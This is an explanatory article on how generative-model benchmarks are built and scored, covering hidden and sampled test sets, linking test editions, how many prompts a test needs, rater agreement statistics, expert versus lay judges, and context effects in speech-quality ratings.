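*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, has 1,200 hidden items. Its maintainers published a hash that fixes the items' contents. A program generates the items from a secret key, so if they leak, the maintainers can choose a new key and produce a new set from the same rules. Developers who want a score on the hidden items must ask the maintainers to run the test.

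Some testers never want to release the whole set. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed giving auditors a sample from a set whose contents were fixed in advance. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a way to stop the tester from choosing a favorable sample. The tester registers the hashes of all items with several independent servers. A few seconds later, random numbers from a public source that no single party controls determine which items the tester must reveal.

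This works well against widespread problems but not against rare ones. If the tester must reveal 10% of the items, the sample will include at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. A tester could also secretly register several versions and show only the best sample. With ten bad items among 1,000, one sample has a 35% chance of including none of them, and the chance that at least one of five samples includes none is 88%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by agreeing on a name for each audit in advance and having the servers accept only one registration under it.

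A hash lets readers check that the prompts have not changed since the tester published it, but not whether the prompts were good, whether they represent what users want, or whether the developers of a favoured model had already seen them.

### Linking two editions of a test

Except for a fixed list with a published hash, all of these methods change the prompts, and the new prompts may differ in difficulty. In *UniGenBench++*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked how much a new set of prompts affects a ranking. Their image benchmark has 600 prompts, and an AI model judges whether each picture meets a list of requirements, so the benchmark measures accuracy more than taste. They had a different AI model write 150 new pairs of English and Chinese prompts by the same rules, and gave them to ten image generators.

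The new ranking had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.93 with the original, and the top three models were the same. The Kendall correlation was 0.82, which means that only about four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is encouraging, but the ten models differed widely in quality, and large gaps are easy to reproduce. In a separate check, human raters found that the weakest model met 61% of the requirements and the strongest 94%.

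A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. It would still be 0.93 if every model had scored ten points lower on the new prompts. To track progress, a tester needs to know how much of a change in level comes from the prompts. Linking answers this by running some of the old models on the new edition and using them to place both editions on one scale. In this made-up example, raters score pictures from 1 to 5:

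| | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Old model B | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Average of A and B | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| New model | about 4.6 (estimated) | 4.0 |

The two old models have not changed, but their average is 0.6 points lower on the new edition. The new model's 4.0 therefore corresponds to about 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6 on the old scale. Without this adjustment, the new model would seem only 0.2 points better than the old ones (4.0 against 3.8). With it, the difference is 0.8 points, the same as on the new edition.

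Adding a constant assumes that the new prompts are equally hard for every model. This assumption often fails near the top of the scale. If the new model had scored 4.6 on the new edition, adding the constant would give 5.2 on a scale that ends at 5. If the old models had already scored close to 5 on the old edition, the upper limit would have held their scores down however easy the prompts were, and the measured fall would be too small.

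*UniGenBench++* provides a real example of unequal falls. The researchers made a harder version of the test from requirements that weaker models often failed. The average of the ten strongest models in this analysis fell from 86.08 to 74.65, a difference of 11.43 points. But GPT-4o lost only 6.8 points, while Seedream-3.0 lost 15.9. The harder version also spread the models further apart, raising the standard deviation of their scores from 4.33 to 7.77 points. A better link corrects for the spread as well as the average:

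estimated full score = 86.08 + (hard score − 74.65) × 4.33 / 7.77

| Model | Score on hard version | Estimate from adding 11.43 | Estimate corrected for spread | Actual full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 96.3 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Seedream-3.0 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 81.8 |

Adding a constant is wrong by more than four points for both models, while the second method is wrong by less than one. This is a favourable test, because both models' scores were included in the averages and the hard version is part of the full one. The correction also needs more than two old models, since two scores give a very unreliable estimate of the spread.

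Sometimes the new prompts are harder mainly for old models. Suppose the new edition contains many shop signs, which the old models misspell and the new model writes correctly. The signs would lower the old models' scores by 0.6 points but the new model's by only 0.1. The new model's true score on the old edition would then be 4.1 instead of 4.6. Running the new model on the old prompts as well would reveal the error, unless its developer had trained it on them.

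Linking is impossible if the old models are no longer available. Companies withdraw models, and they sometimes change a model without changing its name. Saved pictures from a withdrawn model can't replace it, because none of them were made from the new prompts. Models that anyone can download are safer for linking, since the tester can keep a copy.

The same raters should also judge the old models' pictures from both editions in the same period. If the 3.8 dates from 2025 and the 3.2 from 2026, and the raters became 0.3 points stricter in between, only half of the fall comes from the prompts. The estimate of 4.6 would still hold if the 2026 raters also scored the new model and were equally strict with all the models. But a tester who used the full 0.6 points as the effect of the new prompts to correct another group's ratings would be wrong by 0.3 points. If the 2026 raters had judged both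 sets of pictures, they would have given the old models 3.5 on the old prompts and 3.2 on the new ones, a difference of 0.3 points due to the prompts alone.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test uses only a small sample of the prompts that people might write, so a model can do well because the sample happens to suit it. If *s* is the standard deviation of a model's scores from prompt to prompt and *n* is the number of prompts, the standard error of the model's average is

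standard error = *s* / √*n*

If *s* is 1 point on a 5-point scale, the result is:

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 |
| 48 | 0.14 | ±0.28 |
| 400 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |

With one prompt, the margin of error covers almost the whole scale. Going from 48 to 400 prompts takes more than eight times as much work and reduces the margin to about a third of its size.

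More drawings of the same prompt are a poor substitute for more prompts. Suppose the standard deviation of 1 point comes from real differences between prompts (0.8 points) and random variation between drawings of the same prompt (0.6 points), since √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. With 48 drawings of one prompt, the standard error is √(0.8² + 0.6²/48), or about 0.80. With one drawing for each of 48 prompts, it is about 0.14. Repeated drawings of the pelican can give a more precise estimate of how well a model draws pelicans on bicycles, but little information about how well it draws other things.

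*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) compared four image generators on 48 difficult prompts. To find difficult prompts, the researchers asked an AI model to rate the difficulty of about 7,000 descriptions, and so many tied for the highest rating that they chose among them at random. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 scored 82.3, and the other two scored 65.7 and 63.3.

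The 2.5-point lead may be due to luck. When two models draw the same prompts, the relevant *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on each prompt. If that is 20 points, the standard error of the lead is 20/√48, or 2.9 points, which is larger than the lead. The lead would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level only if the standard deviation were below about 9 points. That seems unlikely, since FLUX.2 scored only 50 on a prompt for a car-shaped mailbox. The gap of more than 16 points between the top two models and the others is much less likely to be due to luck.

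Even several hundred prompts may not separate models with similar scores. *UniGenBench++* has 600 prompts and uses each in four versions. It drew random samples from these prompts 10,000 times, recalculating the scores and ranking ten leading models each time. The first four models kept their places in nearly all repetitions, but FLUX.2-dev and Nano Banana, which scored 85.66 and 84.93, sometimes swapped fifth and sixth place.

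### Reasons to keep some prompts fixed

Outsiders can easily check tests that use fixed prompts. Willison published the script for the pelican test with the first sixteen drawings in 2024, so anyone with access to the models could repeat it. Fixed prompts also leave a record, such as Gally's two sets of octopuses, that readers can judge for themselves if they distrust the ratings. With a private set, readers have to trust the tester until the prompts become public.

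Repeating the same prompts also makes the comparison depend less on which prompts were chosen. A set with unusually hard subjects lowers both the old and the new model's scores, so much of the effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the two models' scores on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.6. With 48 fixed prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (1 − 0.6) / 48), or 0.13 points. With an independent set of 48 prompts for each model, it is √(2/48), or 0.20 points. The tester would need 120 prompts per model to match the precision of the fixed set.

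Running the old model on the new prompts gives the same benefit, but only while the old model is available. Errors also build up when each edition is linked only to the one before it. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.13 points, the standard error after ten links is 0.13 × √10, or about 0.41 points. Keeping a few old models for many editions shortens the chain of links.

Despite these advantages, fixed prompts can still become saturated or be deliberately trained on, so it makes sense to combine them with new prompts. Kiela and colleagues recommended testing models on every earlier round as well as the latest, just as programmers keep old software tests when they write new ones. Otherwise, evaluators might miss that a model has improved on the latest prompts but become worse at something earlier rounds tested.

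A combined test can also suggest that a model was trained on the public prompts. Suppose the design studio uses ten fixed public prompts and fifty new private ones, and gives both sets to last year's model and this year's. The new model is better by 0.8 points on the public prompts but only by 0.3 on the private ones. The extra 0.5 points could mean that its developer trained it on the public prompts. But under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of that extra gain is √(0.8/10 + 0.8/50), or 0.31 points, so it could also be due to chance. The studio would need more public prompts before it could conclude that the developer had trained on them.

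## Why raters disagree and how disagreement is measured

The choice of raters can change a score as much as the choice of prompts. In the design studio's test, 25 colleagues gave the same lighthouse an average rating of 3.9, but some may have given it a 5 and others a 2. A larger panel would average out most of the differences caused by inattention. But if half the studio dislikes watercolours, a larger panel would only measure the studio's mix of tastes more precisely, and that mix may be different next year.

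### Sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | Effect of adding raters |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater presses 2 instead of 4 | Random slips cancel out |
| Unclear instructions | Some raters grade realism, others beauty | The average still combines two questions |
| Ambiguous prompts | Some raters expect an aircraft from "plane", others a flat surface | The average still combines two readings |
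| Different weights | One rater cares most about the drawing, another about the colours | The average depends on how many raters of each kind take part |
| Different expertise | An editor objects to clichés that other readers enjoy | The average depends on the share of editors |
| Settled taste | Some people dislike watercolours | The average depends on the share who do |

Some errors from careless rating do not cancel out, however many people take part. Raters who click at random, for example, pull every average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose attentive raters would give two models average scores of 4.5 and 3.5, but one rater in five clicks at random, with an average of 3. The models then score 4.2 and 3.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 points.

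Adding raters also doesn't help when most people overlook the same fault. In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate whether generated pictures were consistent with the real world. One picture showed an open book with meaningless marks instead of print, and two of its three raters gave it the top score.

Raters can also agree about every quality of a work and still disagree about the whole. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, describe a reader's judgement of a text as a weighted sum:

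judgement = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the amount of some quality in the text, and each *w* is how much the reader cares about it. In this made-up example, two readers agree that story A is more readable and story B more original:

| Story | Readability | Originality | Reader 1 (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Reader 2 (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

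Reader 1 prefers A and Reader 2 prefers B, and neither has made a mistake. A panel with equal numbers of both kinds of reader would give each story 3.5. If four out of five members were like Reader 1, A would score about half a point higher than B.

Marco and colleagues looked for such weights in five existing collections, in which 101 readers judged a total of 1,471 stories by people and AI models. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood, and trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. Readers fell into two groups according to the features that most influenced these predictions. One group, mostly readers without literary training, gave more weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety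 of style and the emotional course of the story.

It is clearer that the weights differ than that the difference is linked to expertise. Each collection used only one kind of reader, such as business students or critics, and had its own stories and rating questions. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the stories and questions.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

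The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters each sort 100 pictures into good and bad:

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 pictures, or 80%. But two people who each called 80% of the pictures good without looking at them would agree on 68% by chance. Both would say "good" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and "bad" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

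Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters exceed this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products, as above, gives the chance agreement. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

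Kappa depends heavily on how often the raters use each category. In all three rows of the next table, the raters agree on 80% of the pictures:

| Share that each rater calls good | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

If generators improve until raters call 90% of the pictures good instead of 50%, kappa can fall sharply even though the raters agree as often as before. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for such lopsided cases, estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 pictures above, it puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which gives an AC1 of (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.71. Kappa for the same verdicts is 0.375, so one test's AC1 can't be meaningfully compared with another test's kappa.

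For three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa. It has the same form, but observed agreement is the share of all pairs of raters who agree, and chance agreement is calculated from all raters' pooled verdicts.

In their basic forms, these statistics count a 5 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 5 against a 1. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

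For ratings from 1 to 5, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference, so 5 against 1 counts sixteen times as much as 5 against 4. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same picture. The expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings in the data, including ratings of different pictures. Alpha works with any number of raters and does not require everyone to rate every picture.

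Alpha also falls when all the outputs are of similar quality. Suppose two raters judge a set of four very different pictures and a set of four good ones:

| | Varied set | Similar set |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Picture 2 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| Picture 3 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 5 |
| Picture 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Observed disagreement | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement | 5.71 | 0.57 |
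| Alpha | 0.825 | 0.125 |

The raters are closer together on the similar set, where they give two of the pictures identical ratings, but alpha is much lower. The low value accurately reflects that these ratings can't show which of the four good pictures is best. But as models converge in quality, a benchmark's alpha can fall every year even if the raters are just as careful. Publishing the typical difference between raters in points alongside alpha would help readers tell whether alpha fell because the models became more similar or because the raters became less careful.

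### Agreement in two recent image tests

Two image studies from October 2026 show how much agreement can vary within one study. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators obey prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-wooden bench". Three people from a pool of 36 judged each of 600 images by answering yes-or-no questions about the objects and statements in the prompt. The questions contained no negation, so raters were asked whether the bench was wooden, and "no" meant that the image matched the prompt.

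| | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 2,249 | 523 |
| All three raters gave the same answer | 88.3% | 70.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.730 | 0.602 |

The difference in kappa understates the difference in how often people disagreed. When one of three raters dissents, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. The share of agreeing pairs was therefore 0.883 + 0.117/3, or 92%, on affirmative statements and 0.702 + 0.298/3, or 80%, on negated ones. Pairs of raters disagreed two and a half times as often on the negated statements. The kappas are closer together because the answers on affirmative statements were more concentrated on one option, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 71% on affirmative statements and 50% on negated ones.

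Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that negation is harder for people as well as for models. But the affirmative group is more than four times as large as the negated group, even though the benchmark's prompts contain equal numbers of positive and negated statements. The affirmative group probably includes the questions about whether an object is in the picture, and people rarely disagree about those. A comparison limited to materials, colours and positions might show a smaller gap.

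The raters in *TerraVis* had a less clear-cut task. They gave each picture a score from 1 to 5 for whether it could exist in the real world, with deductions for faults such as a six-fingered hand or a cup that hovers. Before scoring, they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the picture had any such fault. Three people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each picture, and the instructions were the same for both sets of prompts:

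| Prompt set | Pictures | Alpha for the 1–5 scores | Gwet's AC1 for the yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-T2I | 500 | 0.686 | 0.603 |
| GenAI-Bench | 4,000 | 0.513 | 0.555 |

GenAI-Bench's prompts may explain its lower agreement, because they more often ask for dragons, animals that behave like people and other impossible things. A rater then has to decide whether a well-drawn dragon is a fault. The instructions listed dragons as a violation, but some raters may have felt that a picture should not lose marks for following its prompt. One GenAI-Bench picture received a 1, a 3 and a 5. It is also possible that the pictures in one set varied less in quality, and the alphas alone can't rule this out. In either case, alpha depends on the raters, the instructions and the pictures, so a tester can't assume that the alpha from an old set of prompts will hold for a new one.

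### Expert and lay readers

The clearest evidence that different groups can rank the same outputs in opposite orders comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. The writers came from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers then chose the better of two passages with the same content, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

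The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated members of the public. In the first part of the experiment, the models worked from written instructions and sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

The paper gives the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. For prompted models, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 among the MFA readers and 1.82 among the general readers. Because each pair has exactly one winner, such a ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and it can be converted into the share of choices that went to the AI:

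| Readers | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI chosen | Kappa, prompted | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | about 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General | about 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The MFA readers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while the general readers preferred the AI passages. When the AI passages came from fine-tuned models, both groups preferred them to the human ones.

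The difference between the groups is large enough to be mistaken for progress. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share among MFA readers by 31 percentage points. Replacing the MFA readers with general readers would have raised it by 30 points without any change to the models. Measured progress also differed between the groups, since the same fine-tuning raised the AI's share among general readers by only 13 points.

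*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same 28 expert writers, along with 131 lay judges, and decides each pair by majority vote. With prompted models, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%, though the lay result could be chance in a sample of 150 pairs. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. The paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier expert result, because the experts and their agreement figures are the same. Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger. Individual experts chose the human passage about 73% of the time, and if three such readers voted independently, the human passage would win about 83% of pairs.

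The 2026 paper also reports the readers' reasons. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. The experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they objected to repetition and overwriting. The experts therefore seem to have used different criteria from the lay judges and applied them more consistently.

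Random clicking doesn't explain the very low agreement among general readers, because it would have kept the AI's share at 50%, but the share was 57% before fine-tuning and 70% after. A group can have a clear preference even when kappa is near zero. Suppose every reader chooses the AI passage in 70% of pairs, but one reader's exceptions are unrelated to another's. Two readers then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, which is exactly the chance level, so kappa is zero. That would mean only that readers don't agree on which pairs are the exceptions. Researchers would have to show the same people the same pairs again to find out whether the exceptions reflect taste or inattention.

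The MFA readers judged work by people with the same training, so they may have rewarded a style that writing programmes teach. The passages were short, and the models date from 2024, so the experts' preference for human writing may not hold against current models. Experts and other readers may still use different criteria even if they come to prefer the same texts.

An earlier experiment had shown that lay readers could prefer AI poetry to poetry by famous authors. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT 3.5 in the style of such poets. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a 7-point scale, and each scored higher than every human poem. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems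 easier to understand.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, judged the poems very differently in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. But that is one critic's opinion, and Porter and Machery did not recruit a group of experts for comparison. Their result shows only what non-experts liked. The prose experiment shows that trained readers can reverse that preference.

The poetry experiment also found that beliefs about the author affect ratings. People told that an AI had written the poems rated overall quality about 0.8 points lower than people told that a human had. Raters still guess when the author is hidden. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the ratings of 230 people who were told nothing about authorship. Each extra point for quality was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the probability that the reader then judged the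 poem to be human-written.

*Beauty Is Human* found the same pattern in an online test with 50 pictures. Among 9,152 people who had judged whether their own favourite was human-made, a picture was 22 percentage points more likely to be judged human-made if it was the person's favourite. The data can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it. If belief does influence liking, two raters with identical taste could disagree because they made different guesses about who made the picture. This matters most for benchmarks that mix human and AI work, since raters who know every output comes from an AI have nothing to guess.

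### Error to reduce or information to report

One view is that disagreement is measurement error, which better raters and clearer questions should reduce. This view fits questions with a right answer. If two people disagree about whether a bench in a picture is wooden, probably one of them looked less carefully or the picture is unclear. Chakrabarty and Dhillon extend this view to literary quality, and take the experts' higher agreement as a reason to recruit them for complex, subjective judgements.

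The experts may have agreed more because their similar backgrounds taught them the same preferences, so their higher agreement does not show that they are right. All 28 lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and nearly all had taken or were taking an MFA. A tester can raise kappa by choosing raters who think alike, but the ratings then reflect the preferences of a narrower audience.

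Marco and colleagues argue, by contrast, that what counts as good writing depends on the reader and that the variation is meaningful. They criticise earlier studies for averaging ratings as if all readers shared one standard. On this view, a benchmark should publish results for each group of readers, or the whole distribution of ratings. The picture in *TerraVis* with scores of 1, 3 and 5 has the same average as one with three 3s, and only the distribution shows that raters disagreed strongly about the first picture.

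This approach has drawbacks. The average rating from all 25 of the studio's raters has a standard error of 0.20 points. Splitting the raters into two groups raises this to about 0.28 for each group's average, and the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.40. A tester who tries many ways of dividing the raters will also find some groups that differ by chance. Calling all disagreement "diversity" would excuse careless raters and badly worded questions.

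The two positions conflict less if testers apply them to different questions. Disagreement about a matter of fact, such as the number of fingers on a hand, is mostly error. Disagreement about a matter of taste is part of the result if it remains after testers have removed careless raters and clarified the question.

Vote counts can sometimes show whether raters who disagree with the majority have different preferences or differ only by chance. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared AI-written titles for 50 medical papers with the originals. The AI titles won 61.8% of the 1,049 votes, but five raters preferred the originals overall. If every rater had had the same 61.8% chance of choosing the AI title on each vote, chance would have led fewer than one of the 21, on average, to favour the originals. The five therefore probably had different tastes or criteria,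 which the pooled figure does not show.

An average can also favour an output that hardly anyone likes best. Suppose ten people rate three posters:

| | Poster A | Poster B | Poster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people who like bold designs | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Four people who like quiet designs | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| One other person | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Number who like it best | 5 | 4 | 1 |

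Poster C has the highest average, although only one person in ten likes it best. It may well be the right choice for a wall everyone has to see. But if each person could choose a poster to take home, nine of the ten would be happier with A or B. A developer who trained a model to raise this average would get more posters like C, so the benchmark would show progress while fewer people found a poster they loved.

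Averages are especially misleading when the mix of raters changes between two dates. Take the shares for prompted AI from the prose experiment, 27% among experts and 57% among general readers, and suppose that a later model does worse with both groups:

| | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Experts on the panel | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 27% | 57% | 80% | 33% |
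| Second year | 22% | 52% | 20% | 46% |

The AI's overall share rises by 13 points even though it falls by 5 points in each group, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. More raters would not correct it, and nobody controls the mix of raters on a public voting site. If the tester publishes results by group, readers can apply the first year's mix to both years. With 80% experts in both years, the AI's share falls from 33% to 28%.

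## How the other items in a test change an absolute score

A score of 4 out of 5 has no fixed meaning, even if the same raters return every year, because people judge an output partly by comparing it with the others in the same session. The same raters might give the same picture of a lighthouse an average of 4 among poor pictures and 3 among excellent ones.

The best evidence comes from synthetic speech, where researchers have relied on mean opinion scores (MOS) for decades and have kept many old recordings they can retest.

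### What happens in a MOS test

In a MOS test, listeners rate one clip at a time on the labelled scale from 1 to 5, and the tester averages the ratings for each system (here, a program that produces or processes speech). In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) ran such tests on codecs, which are programs that compress speech. Each listener rated 20 clips and answered four control questions, and each clip received eight ratings.

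Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter found in *Are we using enough listeners?* that more than 60% of the speech synthesis papers from a large 2014 conference relied on fewer than 20 listeners. Their analysis of one large test suggested that the pattern of significant differences becomes stable only with more than 30. But adding listeners doesn't reduce the influence of the other clips, because every listener hears the same set.

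### Range-equalizing bias and Parducci's theory

The main effect is called range-equalizing bias. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes it as listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale, whatever the quality of the samples. Researchers also compare the scale to a "rubber ruler", because listeners stretch it to fit the samples they hear.

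The idea is older than synthetic speech. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci published range-frequency theory, which explains a rating as a compromise between two habits. People divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal steps, and they also try to use each label about equally often. For a scale from 1 to 5, the theory can be written as

score = 1 + 4 × [*w* × (*q* − worst) / (best − worst) + (1 − *w*) × (rank − 1) / (*n* − 1)]

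Here *q* is the item's quality, *n* is the number of items, and the rank counts upwards from the worst item. The weight *w* determines how much the first habit matters compared with the second. With *w* = 0.5, a picture of quality 60 on a made-up scale from 0 to 100 would score as follows:

| Qualities of the five pictures | Position in the range | Position in the ranking | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
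| 20, 40, **60**, 80, 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 20, 25, 30, **60**, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 50, 55, **60**, 80, 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.4 |

In the second set, most of the other pictures are weak, so the picture ranks higher and its score rises by half a point. The third set has no very weak pictures, so a quality of 60 is near the bottom of the range and the score drops.

The theory also applies to colour. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which changing how often blue items appeared shifted the way people sorted colours into categories. Parducci's theory and a rival theory could both predict the shift. In a separate task, people judged how similar colours were without naming a category, and their answers still depended on the mix of colours. The other items may therefore affect how an item looks, as well as which label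 people choose for it.

Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found discrepancies of up to 22% in a widely used type of listening test, and attributed them to the range of quality among the items and how the items were spaced within it. On a scale from 1 to 5, 22% would be about 0.9 points. *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025) compared the effect of spacing with that of the labels printed on the scale. More than 120 listeners rated sets of items whose quality was unevenly spaced, some on a scale with labels and some on one without. The spacing distorted the scale more than the labels did, so removing the labels would not solve the problem.

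### Old voices beside new ones

The Blizzard Challenge is a contest, first held in 2005, in which teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) retested the best system of each older technology from the 2013 contest alongside four modern systems. The modern voices sounded more natural than the old ones, but less natural than a person. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

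According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three old systems kept their order, but a difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. Because listeners gave the top scores to the better voices, the old systems' scores were closer together.

The fall alone does not prove that the modern voices caused it, because listeners' standards may have risen over those nine years. The same researchers later ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 test. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from their research centre, reports that the presence of both better and worse systems affected the scores.

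### Testing only the best voices

Le Maguer and colleagues added better systems. Cooper and Yamagishi did the reverse and removed worse ones. They started with a test of 187 systems, which included some recordings of human speech, and kept roughly the best half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth. New listeners then rated each of these groups in a separate test. All five tests included the same top 11 systems, which can form 55 pairs:

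| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Largest fall from the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

The smaller tests were better at separating good systems. Extra ratings can't fully explain this, because the test of 93 systems found 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. The correction for multiple comparisons could explain part of the rise in significant pairs. If Cooper and Yamagishi based it on all the pairs in each test, it covered 17,391 pairs in the original and only 55 in the smallest, so a difference needed much stronger evidence to count as significant in the original.

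System G, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, had the largest fall, 1.28 points. It averaged 4.12 when rated among 187 systems, about 3.23 among 23, and 2.84 among 11. A reader who saw only the last score would think the voice mediocre, although it had been among the best 11 of the 187.

Some of that fall may come from the change of listeners rather than from the other voices. The original listeners were native Japanese speakers, the new ones were native English speakers, and nobody repeated the full test with the English speakers. The systems with the largest falls in the four new tests all came from the 2011 contest, so English speakers may have disliked something about that year's voices that Japanese speakers did not mind. The fall of 0.39 points between the two smallest tests is better evidence that the other voices affect the score, since both tests used native English speakers,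 although different ones.

### The apparent decline of Tacotron 2

Google's Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, shows how misleading it can be to line up published scores by date. Cooper and Yamagishi collected three of them:

| Year of the paper | MOS reported for Tacotron 2 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.53 |
| 2020 | 4.20 |
| 2022 | 3.01 |

Taken literally, the scores mean that the system got worse by 1.5 points in four years. Cooper and Yamagishi present this as a joke with a serious point, and warn that it is "not at all valid" to compare the three tests directly. The tests differed in their listeners, sentences, training data, system settings and even the steps of the rating scale. The later teams also used their own versions of Tacotron 2, so the voices differed.

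They do consider range-equalizing bias a possible contributor. As speech synthesis improves, researchers naturally compare their new systems with other good ones, so the range of quality in a typical test narrows. A system that was the best in an earlier test may be the worst in a later one.

This can make progress look like decline. A new system published in 2022 with a score of 4.0 would have seemed half a point worse than Tacotron 2's 2018 score. But in a test where Tacotron 2 scored 3.01, that score would have been a large improvement.

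### Raters keep some sense of absolute quality

If raters always spread their scores across the whole scale, the worst system in every test would score close to 1. System G, the worst of the final 11, still averaged 2.84. In the original test, none of the top 11 received a rating of 1. In the smallest test, listeners gave many 1s but still chose high scores more often than low ones, even though they had never heard the weaker systems. Presumably they already had some idea of how a bad synthetic voice sounds.

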